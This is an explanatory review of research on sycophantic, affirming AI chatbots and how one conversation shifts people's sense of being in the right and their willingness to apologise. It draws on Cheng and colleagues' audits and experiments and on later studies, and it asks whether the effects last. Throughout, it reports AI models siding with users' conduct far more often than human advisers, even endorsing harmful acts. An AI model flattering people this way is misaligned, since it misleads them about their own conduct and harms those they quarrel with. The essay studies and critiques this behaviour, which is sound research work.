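# Can one conversation with an affirming AI change how people judge their own conduct, and does the change last?

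## What moral self-assessment is, and what it would mean for a change to last

Moral self-assessment is a person's judgement of whether their own conduct was right, in one episode or in general. People often form that judgement by talking to someone, and many now talk to an AI chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from an AI. Chatbots often side with the user, which researchers usually call sycophancy. Affirming AI is a plainer name for a system that endorses the user's actions, views or self-image, by default or on instruction. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, people who discussed a personal conflict with an affirming AI came away surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, but whether they still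 feel that way weeks later is a separate question.

In an invented example, Marta cancels on her friend Paul two hours before his birthday dinner because she has had a long week and wants to stay in. Paul has already cooked. He writes that he is hurt, she writes that he is being dramatic, and they stop answering each other. That evening Marta describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which replies that she did nothing wrong and had every right to look after herself. A researcher then asks her whether she owes Paul an apology, and she says no. When the researcher asks again a month later, she may say no again or she may have changed her mind. In either case, the chatbot may or may not have influenced her answer.

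### The act, the person and the apology

Marta can judge what she did that evening, judge what sort of friend she is, intend to put things right with Paul, and actually do so. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

Researchers measure the judgement of the act as perceived rightness, a rating, usually from 1 to 7, of how far one was "in the right" in a particular conflict. They measure the intention as repair intention, the stated willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change one's behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the work just mentioned, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked participants how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make the incident better, and change certain aspects of themselves so that it would not happen again. Answers to the three items correlated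 closely enough for the researchers to combine them into one score. The items still differ, since Marta could readily agree that she should apologise but see no reason to change anything about herself.

*The Moral Self-Image Scale* (Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel, 2015) measures how people judge their own character, and treats their answer to "How moral am I?" as something that changes from day to day. The scale lists nine traits, including caring, fair and honest, and asks people to rate themselves on each from 1 (much less so than the person they want to be) to 9 (much more so). Scores changed when people received feedback about their morality and when they recalled good or bad things they had done. Moral identity, meaning how much being moral matters to someone, and general self-esteem are steadier. Marta's moral self-image could therefore fall after the quarrel and recover by the weekend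 without her changing her mind about the dinner. It could also stay the same while she changes her mind completely, if she decides that cancelling was wrong but that she is a considerate friend who made one mistake.

Psychologists who study guilt and shame have long drawn a similar line, between "I did a bad thing" and "I am a bad person". Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, think the line is too neat, because people feel guilty about being selfish as well as about a selfish act, and move from one to the other. The distinction may still matter for what people do next. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept*, a review of earlier findings, describes work by Conway and Peetz in which people who recalled a past wrong in specific terms later made up for it, while people who recalled one in abstract terms kept acting in a similar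 way.

 The same could hold for Marta, depending on whether she remembers a cooked dinner going cold or only a vague sense of being unreliable.

A change in what people intend to do only partly carries over to what they do. Marta may fully intend to ring Paul and never do it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. McDermott (2016) reports that a change of 0.66 standard deviations (a unit explained below) in intention led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour.

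People may fail to apologise more often because they don't think they committed an offence than because they are unwilling to apologise. Schumann and Ross asked men and women to keep diaries of the offences they committed. According to Pacific Standard's *Real Men Do Apologize*, both sexes apologised for about 81 per cent of the acts they counted as offences, and women apologised more often overall because they counted more acts as offences. Schumann (2011), in *When and Why Women Apologize More than Men*, also attributes the difference to how severe people judge an offence to be, not to their willingness to apologise. If this holds generally, a chatbot that persuades Marta she committed no offence removes her usual reason to apologise. However, the diaries are self-reports, and the researchers did not experimentally change anyone's judgement.

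Responsibility-taking, the broadest of these ideas, means accepting one's share of fault, in words or in deeds. *Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how victims read apologies, lists five parts of a complete apology: acknowledging the wrong, expressing regret, accepting responsibility, trying to make amends and promising not to do it again. Marta could text "sorry you were upset", which sounds like an apology but accepts no fault. She could also bring a cake next week without ever saying she was wrong. Perceived rightness and repair intention each cover part of responsibility-taking.

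Miceli and Castelfranchi add that guilty people want to make amends only if they consciously recognise their responsibility. People avoid recognising it by denying that they meant harm, playing down the harm, or deciding that the victim deserved it. An affirming reply can give Marta any of these excuses.

### Affirming a person and agreeing with a claim

Much of the research on sycophancy concerns facts. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user states that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, an error anyone can check by doing the subtraction. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes agreement with false factual claims, which evidence can disprove, from uncritical agreement with a user's interpretations and moral judgements, as in Marta's case.

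A chatbot can affirm users without agreeing with them. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but takes the user's side. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which presents a test for this behaviour, explains it through the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the value people draw from their self-image. A speaker can protect someone's face by praising them or by avoiding anything that would challenge them. A chatbot would protect Marta's face in the second way if it offered her tips for a restful evening and never mentioned the dinner Paul had cooked.

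It is much harder to say when affirmation of this sort is mistaken. A record can show when Marta cancelled, but not whether tiredness was a good enough reason, so researchers need a stand-in for the correct answer. To test AI models, Cheng and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used the top comment as that stand-in. This is a reasonable benchmark for how far a model departs from ordinary opinion, but it reflects the views of one online community that has heard only one side of the story.

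When participants describe quarrels from their own lives, there is usually not even a community verdict to compare their judgements with. An experiment can then show that an affirming AI changed those judgements, but not that it made them less accurate. If Paul had cancelled on Marta three times that year, for example, the chatbot's reply might be fair.

This difficulty has shaped the field. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by the behaviour they covered, and a paper could fall into more than one category. Open agreement with checkable errors appeared in 44 papers, open praise of the user's traits or abilities in 12, and open endorsement of the user's emotions in 11. Findings about agreement with checkable errors don't necessarily apply to cases like Marta's.

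### How an experiment measures the shift

Asking Marta alone would reveal little, since she might have thought she was right before she opened the chatbot. Experimenters therefore recruit hundreds of people with quarrels of their own and randomly assign each person to a version of the AI, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. The immediate effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings right after the conversation.

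The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. That group may talk to a disapproving AI, which is instructed to tell users they acted wrongly, or to a neutral AI, which is instructed to offer several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A no-AI control group answers the same questions without talking to an AI. Suppose the average rightness rating is 5.0 after an affirming AI, 4.0 after a disapproving one and 4.8 with no AI. The affirming AI's effect is then 1.0 point compared with the disapproving AI and 0.2 points compared with no AI.

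Something like this happened in an experiment on economic and social decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, then had some of them consult a chatbot. People with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they consulted an ordinary chatbot than if they had no chat, even though the chatbot favoured the user's leaning. A version instructed to be more sycophantic left people further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, and its effect was not detectably different from having no chat.

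A point on a 7-point scale is also hard to compare with a point on another scale, so researchers often report a standardised effect, *d*. This is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who had used an affirming AI over three weeks rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people who had used a neutral one. The gap is 0.19 points and *d* is 0.20, so the standard deviation must be about 0.95. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

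### What could happen in the month between the two questions

Suppose that on the first evening, people in Marta's position average 5 for perceived rightness after talking with an affirming AI, while the comparison group averages 4. This one-point gap could then develop in several ways.

The effect could last, so that a month later the two groups still differ by about a point, although nobody has discussed the quarrel with the AI again. It could also fade. Retention is the share of the immediate effect still present, so if the one-point difference shrinks to a quarter of a point after a month, retention is 25 per cent. If an effect shrinks at a constant rate, researchers can also state its half-life, the time it takes to halve. Some effects fade to nothing, and others level off before reaching zero.

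The remaining possibilities arise only if people keep going back, as Marta would if she consulted the chatbot after every disagreement. Build-up means that the effect grows over repeated conversations beyond what the latest one alone produces. If one conversation produces a gap of one point between the groups, for example, the gap might be two points after the tenth. A gap that stayed at one point after every conversation would not count as build-up, because each new conversation might only be replacing an effect that had worn off. Habituation means that people respond less to each further conversation of the same kind. By the tenth time Marta reads that she did nothing wrong, the reply may have little effect on how she judges her conduct.

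The effect of the AI is the gap between the groups, so a later measurement needs the comparison group as much as the first one did. A single person's answers can mislead. Suppose Marta's rating drops from 5 to 4 over the month because her temper has cooled. If the comparison group's rating has dropped from 4 to 3 in the same time, the effect has lasted in full. If she instead stays at 5 while the comparison group rises to 5, the effect has gone even though her answer never changed.

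Some effects can also last longer than others. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 53 people discussed other people's misdeeds with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Two weeks later, their ratings of how immoral the acts were still showed the shift, but the overall shift in how much punishment they thought the wrongdoers deserved had disappeared. The study was small and concerned strangers' conduct, but it gives a reason not to assume that changes in perceived rightness and repair intention will fade together. Even if a change does fade, it may be too late to make amends. If Marta lets a month go by without writing to Paul, he may have stopped expecting her to by the time she changes her mind.

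A rating taken minutes after one conversation cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because in all of them the groups are at 5 and 4 on the first evening. The possibilities differ only in what happens later. A larger sample would measure the first gap more precisely but would provide no information about the second month or the tenth conversation.

Cheng and colleagues took their ratings at this early point. In their live experiment, participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with the AI about a real conflict, wrote down their impressions and filled in the scales. The researchers then told them that the experiment had assigned the AI's stance and that it was not a real judgement of their behaviour. This explanation protects participants, but asking the same people again a month later would measure the combined effect of the conversation and the explanation. As of December 2026,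 no published trial appears to have measured responsibility-taking again later after an affirming conversation.

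## What changes right after one conversation with an affirming AI

Cheng and colleagues have measured the immediate effect most fully. Their March 2026 article in *Science* combines an audit of 11 AI models with three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In every experiment, some people received replies that took their side and others received replies that told them they had acted wrongly. None of the experiments included a neutral AI.

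### How often AI models take the user's side

The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had blamed, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, they calculated the share of replies taking a clear stance that endorsed what the user had done or planned.

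Human advisers endorsed the user in 39 per cent of such replies to the advice requests. The article puts the models "48%" higher, meaning 48 percentage points. The model-by-model figures in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 version run from 77 to 94 per cent and average about 87, more than twice the human rate. The headline figure of 49 is also in percentage points. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), it covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts together. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero, so a percentage increase over it can't be calculated. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* understates the gap by describing a chatbot as 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm the user.

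These rates exclude most replies, because both the models and the human advisers usually answered the question without openly judging the user. The models explicitly endorsed the user in roughly 25 per cent of all their replies, and the human advisers in roughly 12 per cent.

The models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers selected only posts where the community had blamed the poster. Every disagreement with the community therefore counts as affirmation, and a model that answered at random would score about 50 per cent. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts, but there is no human figure for comparison.

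Strangers on Reddit may also be blunter than friends, a concern Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised in a letter to *Science*. Cheng and colleagues replied that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results, and that nobody yet knows whether people closer to the advice-seeker would differ more or less from the AI. Simanaitis (2026) quotes both the letter and the reply in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

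The audit dates from 2025, but newer models still lean the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026, on their economic and social decision tasks. They found that every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, with no trend over time. Anthropic, however, reports half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic puts the rate at 25 per cent of Claude's conversations about relationships, against 9 per cent of all its guidance conversations. Rates also depend on how people access a model, as the title of *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) indicates, so an audit run through programming interfaces may not match what chat app users see.

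### Two experiments with imagined dilemmas

In Study 2a, 804 people each read one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit and imagined being the person who had posted it. In one, a man spending Christmas at his brother's home tells his family that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the day. In all four cases, the Reddit community had blamed the poster and the AI model GPT-4o had not. Participants didn't know about either verdict.

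Each participant then read a single reply. The affirming reply to the pregnancy story tells the man that he handled things as cautiously as he could and shouldn't feel guilty. The disapproving reply tells him that he acted inconsiderately and could have told his parents privately at a better time. GPT-4o wrote both replies, basing the disapproving one on a human commenter's arguments.

People who read an affirming reply rated themselves 2.07 points higher on the 7-point scale of perceived rightness than people who read a disapproving one, and their repair intention was 1.34 points lower. In Study 2b, which used the same dilemmas with 801 other people, the differences were 1.55 points for perceived rightness and 1.04 points for repair intention.

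These effects are large, but the quarrel was someone else's. Participants knew only what they had read in a paragraph and had no relationship to lose.

### A real quarrel and a live conversation

Study 3 used conflicts from participants' own lives. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and kept the 800 who passed an attention check and had experienced something "very similar" to one of four situations: upsetting a partner through contact with an ex or a friend, meddling in someone else's business, leaving someone out, or making someone uncomfortable by sharing good news.

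Each participant discussed the conflict with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both had instructions to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest actions such as apologising unless the user asked about them. In two example chats that The Decoder describes, the affirming version supports a user's decision not to invite their sister and praises how they communicated, while the disapproving version calls leaving out a brother unjustified and presses the user to consider the other person's perspective.

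Cheng and colleagues also gave the same conversations to commercial models, including GPT-5, and found that these models endorsed users about as often as the affirming version did. The affirming condition therefore resembles what people would get from a commercial product at the time, but none of the commercial models they tested behaved like the disapproving version.

The table gives the difference between the affirming and disapproving conditions in each experiment, with its 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data).

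| Experiment | Participants | Conflict | Rise in perceived rightness | Fall in repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a | 804 | Imagined | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| Study 2b | 801 | Imagined | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.04 (0.71 to 1.36) |
| Study 3 | 800 | Own past conflict | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.75) |

Judging by the width of the intervals in Study 3, the standardised effect was medium-sized for perceived rightness (about 0.6) and small for repair intention (about 0.26). The kind of conflict affected repair intention more than the version of the AI did. Whichever version they talked to, people who had left someone out scored about 0.67 points higher on repair intention than people who had meddled in someone's business.

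### Why the effects were smaller for real conflicts

The published percentages imply rough averages for each group. Perceived rightness averaged between 5.1 and 5.3 after an affirming reply in all three experiments. After a disapproving reply, it averaged about 3.3 in Study 2a and 3.6 in Study 2b, where the quarrels were imagined, but 4.2 in Study 3, where they were real. The gap was narrower in Study 3 because disapproval left people surer that they were right. Repair intention was close to 5 after disapproval in all three experiments, but after affirmation it was higher in Study 3 (about 4.3) than in the other two (3.7 and 3.9).

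Both patterns would make sense if people are harder to persuade when they already have a view. Someone in Marta's position remembers the tone of Paul's messages and his earlier cancellations, so a chatbot's verdict is only one of the things she weighs. She also has a friendship to keep, so she may want to apologise even if she thinks she was right.

Differences in design could have produced the same result. The imagined dilemmas came from posts in which the community had blamed the poster, so the disapproving replies could contain good arguments. For Study 3 the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, and the disapproving AI had to find fault using only the account of a user who could argue back. The researchers screened for people who had been through a similar situation but did not ask whether the quarrel was still open, and someone who apologised years ago has little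 left to repair.

The imagined dilemmas also differed from Study 3 in having participants write to the other person before rating themselves. They were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, and putting their position in writing may have strengthened it. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered.

### What people wrote to the other person

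Those messages are the experiments' closest measure of behaviour. In an exploratory analysis (one not specified in advance), Cheng and colleagues found that 75 per cent of writers apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an affirming one.

This agrees with the ratings and does not rely on a 7-point scale. However, the messages were written for imagined dilemmas, to people the writers had never met, and nobody sent them. The writers were also asked to explain who was right, so they may have repeated the verdict they had just read. No comparable figure exists for the 800 people who discussed their own conflicts, and actual apologies would be a better test.

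### Warmth, labels and perceived objectivity

Study 2a tested whether a friendly tone contributes to the effect of affirmation. In each condition, half the participants got a reply in the style of a close friend, opening with "Hey there", and the other half got the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. Style made no detectable difference to perceived rightness or repair intention, and it didn't detectably change the effect of affirmation on either. The estimates don't rule out a modest influence. For perceived rightness, the data are compatible with anything from the friendly style weakening the effect of affirmation by about half a point to strengthening it by about 0.4. Even so, making a chatbot sound colder while it still tells users they are right would probably change little.

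In Study 2b, all participants read AI-written replies in the neutral style, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written the reply. That half trusted the source more, rated the reply as better and were more willing to return for advice. The stated source had no detectable effect on how participants judged the conflict. Telling users that advice comes from an AI may therefore lower their opinion of the advice without making them less likely to follow it.

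In Study 2b, affirmation raised perceived rightness and lowered repair intention more among participants who considered the adviser objective. The researchers measured this perception rather than assigning it, so the direction of causation is uncertain. People may be more open to a verdict from an adviser they consider objective, or they may come to consider the adviser objective because they accepted its flattering verdict.

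Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written impressions for remarks about objectivity or fairness and found them in 7 per cent of those about the affirming AI and 8 per cent of those about the disapproving one. Stanford reports that participants called both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, and infers that they could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because more than nine in ten participants did not mention objectivity or fairness. The disapproving AI was instructed to find fault, so calling it objective was also a mistake.

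The researchers also tested whether age, gender, personality or experience with AI changed the effect on people's judgements. A positive attitude to AI strengthened the effect on perceived rightness in Study 2a but not reliably in Study 3, and no other trait made a consistent difference. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. The results suggest that the effect is not confined to one vulnerable group, but experiments with about 800 people can easily miss moderate differences between groups.

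### Trust and willingness to return

Participants preferred the AI that took their side. Across the three experiments, they rated its replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher for quality, and rated themselves 0.61 to 0.96 points more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and integrity more.

Participants said they were willing to use the affirming AI again, which matters for whether the effect lasts because further conversations could renew it if it fades. But the researchers did not observe whether anyone came back, and it is not surprising that people would prefer this AI to one that calls their conduct morally unacceptable.

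### Why affirming replies might reduce the wish to make amends

Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirming replies make people focus more on themselves. In the live chats, the affirming AI mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving AI and raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its messages. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that people who focus on themselves are less inclined to repair a relationship. In Marta's case, a chatbot that talks only about her tiring week gives her little reason to think about Paul.

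The absence of the other person's perspective is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's verdict, and everything else in the replies changed with it. It is hard to tell people they treated someone badly without mentioning that person, so the missing perspective could be a by-product of the verdict. Participants may have become less willing to apologise because the AI told them they had done nothing wrong, and might have reacted the same way if it had also described the other person's feelings at length.

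Comparing individual chats would not settle the matter either, because users steered the conversations. Someone who already felt guilty would probably bring up the other person more often, which would lead the AI to do the same. An experiment would have to vary the AI's verdict and its attention to the other person separately. One affirming AI could tell Marta that she was entitled to cancel and also describe what the evening was like for Paul, while another could give the same verdict and leave him out. If people who talked to the first AI were more willing to apologise, attention to the other person would be part of the cause.

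### When the researchers took each measurement

The studies measured every outcome in a single sitting. In Study 2a, which took about 12 minutes, participants read the dilemma and the reply, wrote down their reaction and their message, and then gave all their ratings. Study 2b followed nearly the same procedure. In Study 3, which took about 20 minutes, participants gave all their ratings, including trust and willingness to return, shortly after the chat.

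Cheng and colleagues describe no rating of the conflict before the AI's reply and no later follow-up, either in the published article or in the more detailed methods of the 2025 version. The difference between the groups is still a sound estimate of the immediate effect. But without an earlier rating, the study cannot show how many people changed their minds, or whether those who talked to the affirming AI became surer than they had been before the conversation.

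## Whether affirmation or the comparison condition produces the difference

In Study 3, people who talked to the affirming AI rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to the disapproving AI. The affirming AI may have made people more sure they were right, the disapproving AI may have made people less sure, or both. A third group that rated its quarrels without talking to any AI would have shown how much each contributed, but Cheng and colleagues did not include one.

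### Splitting the gap in two

The gap between two groups equals the sum of their distances from a third group:

affirming − disapproving = (affirming − no AI) + (no AI − disapproving)

The first bracket is how much affirmation raises people's ratings, and the second is how much criticism lowers them. In Study 3, ratings averaged about 5.20 after the affirming AI and 4.16 after the disapproving one, so the left-hand side is 1.04 points. (The researchers' regression gives a slightly smaller figure of 1.03.) The table shows how the split between the two brackets depends on the missing third average.

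| Average rating with no AI (hypothetical) | Effect of the affirming AI | Effect of the disapproving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4.16 | +1.04 | 0 |
| 4.68 | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| 5.20 | 0 | −1.04 |
| 5.50 | −0.30 | −1.34 |

In the last row, even the affirming conversation leaves people less sure than no conversation would have. This could happen if describing a quarrel in detail reminds people of their own part in it. The missing average could also be below 4.16, in which case the disapproving AI made people surer too, perhaps because they spent eight rounds defending themselves.

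In the first row, the chatbot gives someone like Marta confidence that she would not otherwise have had. In the third, she ends up where she would have been if she had never used the chatbot, and the experiment shows only that a critical chatbot would have changed her mind. She may still have lost something if she wanted an honest opinion and didn't get one. The 0.49-point gap in repair intention could likewise come from the affirming AI talking people out of apologising or from the disapproving AI talking them into it.

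How much each condition contributes to the difference also affects how to interpret a later measurement. If the gap had halved after a month, the affirmed group might have lost its extra confidence, or the criticised group might have recovered from the criticism. Only the first would show how long the effect of affirmation lasts.

Affirmation seems to have raised one participant's confidence. *Seeking a sounding board* (The Star, 2026) describes a man who had argued with his partner about talking to his ex-girlfriend. He began by conceding that he might be playing down his partner's emotions, but a few messages later he had decided that she was in the wrong and that her anger was a red flag. This is only one conversation, and he might have talked himself into the same view while telling the story to anyone.

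Experiments can practically include more comparison groups. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, some participants talked to an affirming chatbot, a disagreeing one, or one with no special instructions, while others talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic.

### Whether a reply can be neutral

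Cheng and colleagues say they did not include a neutral AI because people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicitly affirming. This is plausible. If Marta asks whether she did something wrong and receives a balanced list of considerations, she may take the absence of criticism as approval. Affirming replies can also look neutral. Stanford reports that the AI models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use neutral-sounding, academic language instead.

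The explanation gives a good reason why a neutral AI is hard to build, but it doesn't justify leaving out a control group that doesn't use AI, because people who receive no reply cannot misread one.

If neutral replies affect people as affirming ones do, the neutral and affirming groups would end up with similar ratings, and nearly all of the 1.04-point difference would lie between neutral and disapproving. A chatbot could then produce much the same ratings as the affirming AI just by not criticising anyone, and removing the affirming AI's praise would change little. But people may interpret a reply as approving without becoming surer that they were right, so how they read neutral replies cannot establish how much of the difference lies on either side of the neutral group.

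Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team included two researchers from the *Science* article, later built a neutral AI in two steps. GPT-4o first wrote a reply without being told whose side to take. Such replies still tend to favour the user, so a language model then removed any remaining validating language. In one of their single-conversation studies, people rated the affirming AI well above the neutral one for validation and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.73). The two can therefore come across differently to users, although some may still have read approval into the neutral replies.

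Comparing an affirming AI with a neutral one isolates the effect of affirmation, because both groups have a conversation. Comparing an affirming AI with no AI measures the effect of the whole conversation, including the time spent thinking about the quarrel and any new consideration the chatbot brings up. A neutral AI that describes Paul's side may lower Marta's confidence, so affirmation could look harmful compared with the neutral AI even if it does no harm compared with no AI.

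### Blame and perspective-taking against a neutral AI

Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral comparison in a preregistered study of 1,099 people. They wanted to explain the lower social satisfaction they had found after three weeks with an affirming AI. Perhaps the AI had given people a worse opinion of those they had quarrelled with.

The study did not support this explanation. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the affirming AI did not blame the other person more than people who had talked to the neutral AI. They were also no less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

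The article reports this in a footnote without estimates or confidence intervals and leaves the details to a supplement. Given the number of participants, and assuming they were divided evenly between the two AIs, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect of *d* = 0.26, the approximate size of the effect on repair intention in Study 3. It had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 and could easily have missed a smaller one.

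This null result does not contradict the *Science* article, because the two studies used different comparisons and measured different outcomes. Study 3 compared affirmation with disapproval and asked people how far they were in the right, while the later study compared affirmation with neutrality and asked about the other person. Marta could become surer that she was entitled to cancel dinner without thinking any worse of Paul, who had good reason to be upset.

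There are two ways to reconcile them. Affirmation may raise perceived rightness without changing blame, in which case a neutral comparison would still show an effect on perceived rightness. Or affirmation may have little effect on either, in which case disapproval produced most of the gap in Study 3. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues weakly supports the second explanation. After each session, people who used the affirming AI felt more certain of their views than people who used an AI that challenged them, but not detectably more certain than people who used the neutral AI. However, in the single-conversation study, people rated the affirming AI higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (*d* = 0.39). Neither measure is a rating of who was right in a quarrel.

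Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirming replies make people focus on themselves. If so, people who talked to an affirming AI should consider the other person's perspective less than people who talked to a neutral one, but the study of 1,099 people found no such difference. The contrast in Study 3 could come from the disapproving AI, which mentioned the other person more often and may have made people think about that person more than they otherwise would.

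### An experiment with a no-chat group

Conlon and Schwardmann also criticise the *Science* experiments for lacking a no-AI comparison. Their own experiment has one, but it covers decisions about money, risk and fairness rather than quarrels.

The researchers took 30 tasks from an earlier economics study so that they could not pick tasks likely to give a particular result. Each participant completed ten of them in random order. After reading a task, participants said which of two options they were leaning towards, such as sending a stranger little or nothing, or sending a substantial amount. They then decided without a chat on three or four of the ten tasks. For the others, they first talked for two and a half to four minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a more affirming version, which had an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

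On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the way the participant was leaning, and the added instruction increased this to 77 per cent.

The researchers then measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up, in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

| Condition | Gap between people with opposite leanings | Change compared with no chat |
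|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More affirming chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot moved each side about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the middle. The change of 0.03 after the more affirming version is too small to distinguish from zero.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more affirming of two chatbots left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did. Comparison with the no-chat group shows that the extra affirmation cancelled out the moderating influence of an ordinary conversation. Without that group, Conlon and Schwardmann could reasonably have concluded that affirmation drives people towards more extreme decisions.

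The narrowing was fairly general, with estimates in that direction for 25 of the 30 tasks and at least marginally significant evidence in ten of these. Only one task, in which participants said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant change in the opposite direction. The narrowing did not differ detectably between moral tasks and the others.

But the main estimate of 0.22 may be somewhat too high, because three tasks offered only two options. When nearly everyone on each side already chooses the option they lean toward, almost any change of mind brings the groups closer together. When the researchers used participants' certainty about which option was better instead of their choices on those tasks, the narrowing fell to 0.13.

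### What experts expected, and why people moved towards the middle

Most researchers would have predicted the opposite result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85 per cent correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to favour the user's leaning. Asked what would happen if it did, 82 per cent predicted that people would end up further apart, and only 10 per cent predicted a narrowing at least as large as the one observed. The researchers note that asking about sycophancy first may have made the experts more pessimistic. Even so, the forecasts are a reason not to guess the missing average in Study 3.

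The researchers favor the explanation that even a biased adviser can be informative. An ordinary chatbot that gives three reasons for a decision and two against may still mention something the user had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. People with opposite leanings also ended up closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. These last two patterns are correlations, and the participants' own messages influenced what the chatbot wrote.

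Users may also expect some flattery and discount it. Someone who knows that chatbots usually approve will learn little from approval but may take notice when one raises a doubt. This would explain why the extra affirmation had an effect, since it went beyond what people were used to. It would also fit the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further towards the middle than less frequent users.

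### Why sharing money differs from judging a quarrel

The dictator game is probably the task closest to Marta's situation, because participants, like her, had to weigh their own interests against someone else's. They received $3 and decided how much to send to a randomly chosen stranger. The amount sent was doubled, with a 10 per cent chance that it would be lost. But several differences make it risky to apply the result to Marta.

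A dictator game participant who is leaning towards keeping the money has not acted yet, and so can decide to share it without admitting a mistake. But Marta can change her mind only by accepting that she treated a friend badly. Affirmation may appeal to her more because it spares her that conclusion.

The chatbot also has less information with which to moderate Marta's view of the birthday dinner. It can work out the consequences of sending $1 or $2 from the rules of the game, but it has only her account of the dinner. If she doesn't mention that Paul had already cooked, the chatbot can't remind her. An ordinary chatbot might still moderate her view by asking what the evening was like for him.

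The chatbots in the two experiments were also meant to affirm different things. The more affirming chatbot in the decision tasks supported whichever choice the user was leaning towards, including a generous one. The affirming AI in Study 3 was instructed to endorse what the user had done. If Marta already felt guilty, the first chatbot would agree that she should apologise, and the second would tell her she had nothing to apologise for.

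Finally, the gap between two groups can shrink without changing their combined average. For example, if talking to an ordinary chatbot made people who feel guilty half a point surer that they were right, and people who feel blameless half a point less sure, the two groups would end up a full point closer together. If the groups were equally large, average perceived rightness would stay the same. The narrowing that Conlon and Schwardmann found therefore cannot supply the missing no-AI average for Study 3.

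Conlon and Schwardmann's measures of confidence are closer to perceived rightness. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants were more certain that their final decision was the best one for them, even in tasks without a correct answer. They did not become detectably more certain that their original leaning had been right. A similar conversation about a quarrel might leave Marta surer of a more moderate view, though nobody has tested this. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that affirmation may have stronger effects where people's identity is at stake, and they cite the *Science* experiments as suggestive evidence.

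### Whether the tested AIs resemble the ones people use

We can learn more about everyday life from an experiment if at least one of its AIs behaves like a product people use. In Study 3, only the affirming AI did, so the 1.04-point gap is between a realistic chatbot and an unrealistic one.

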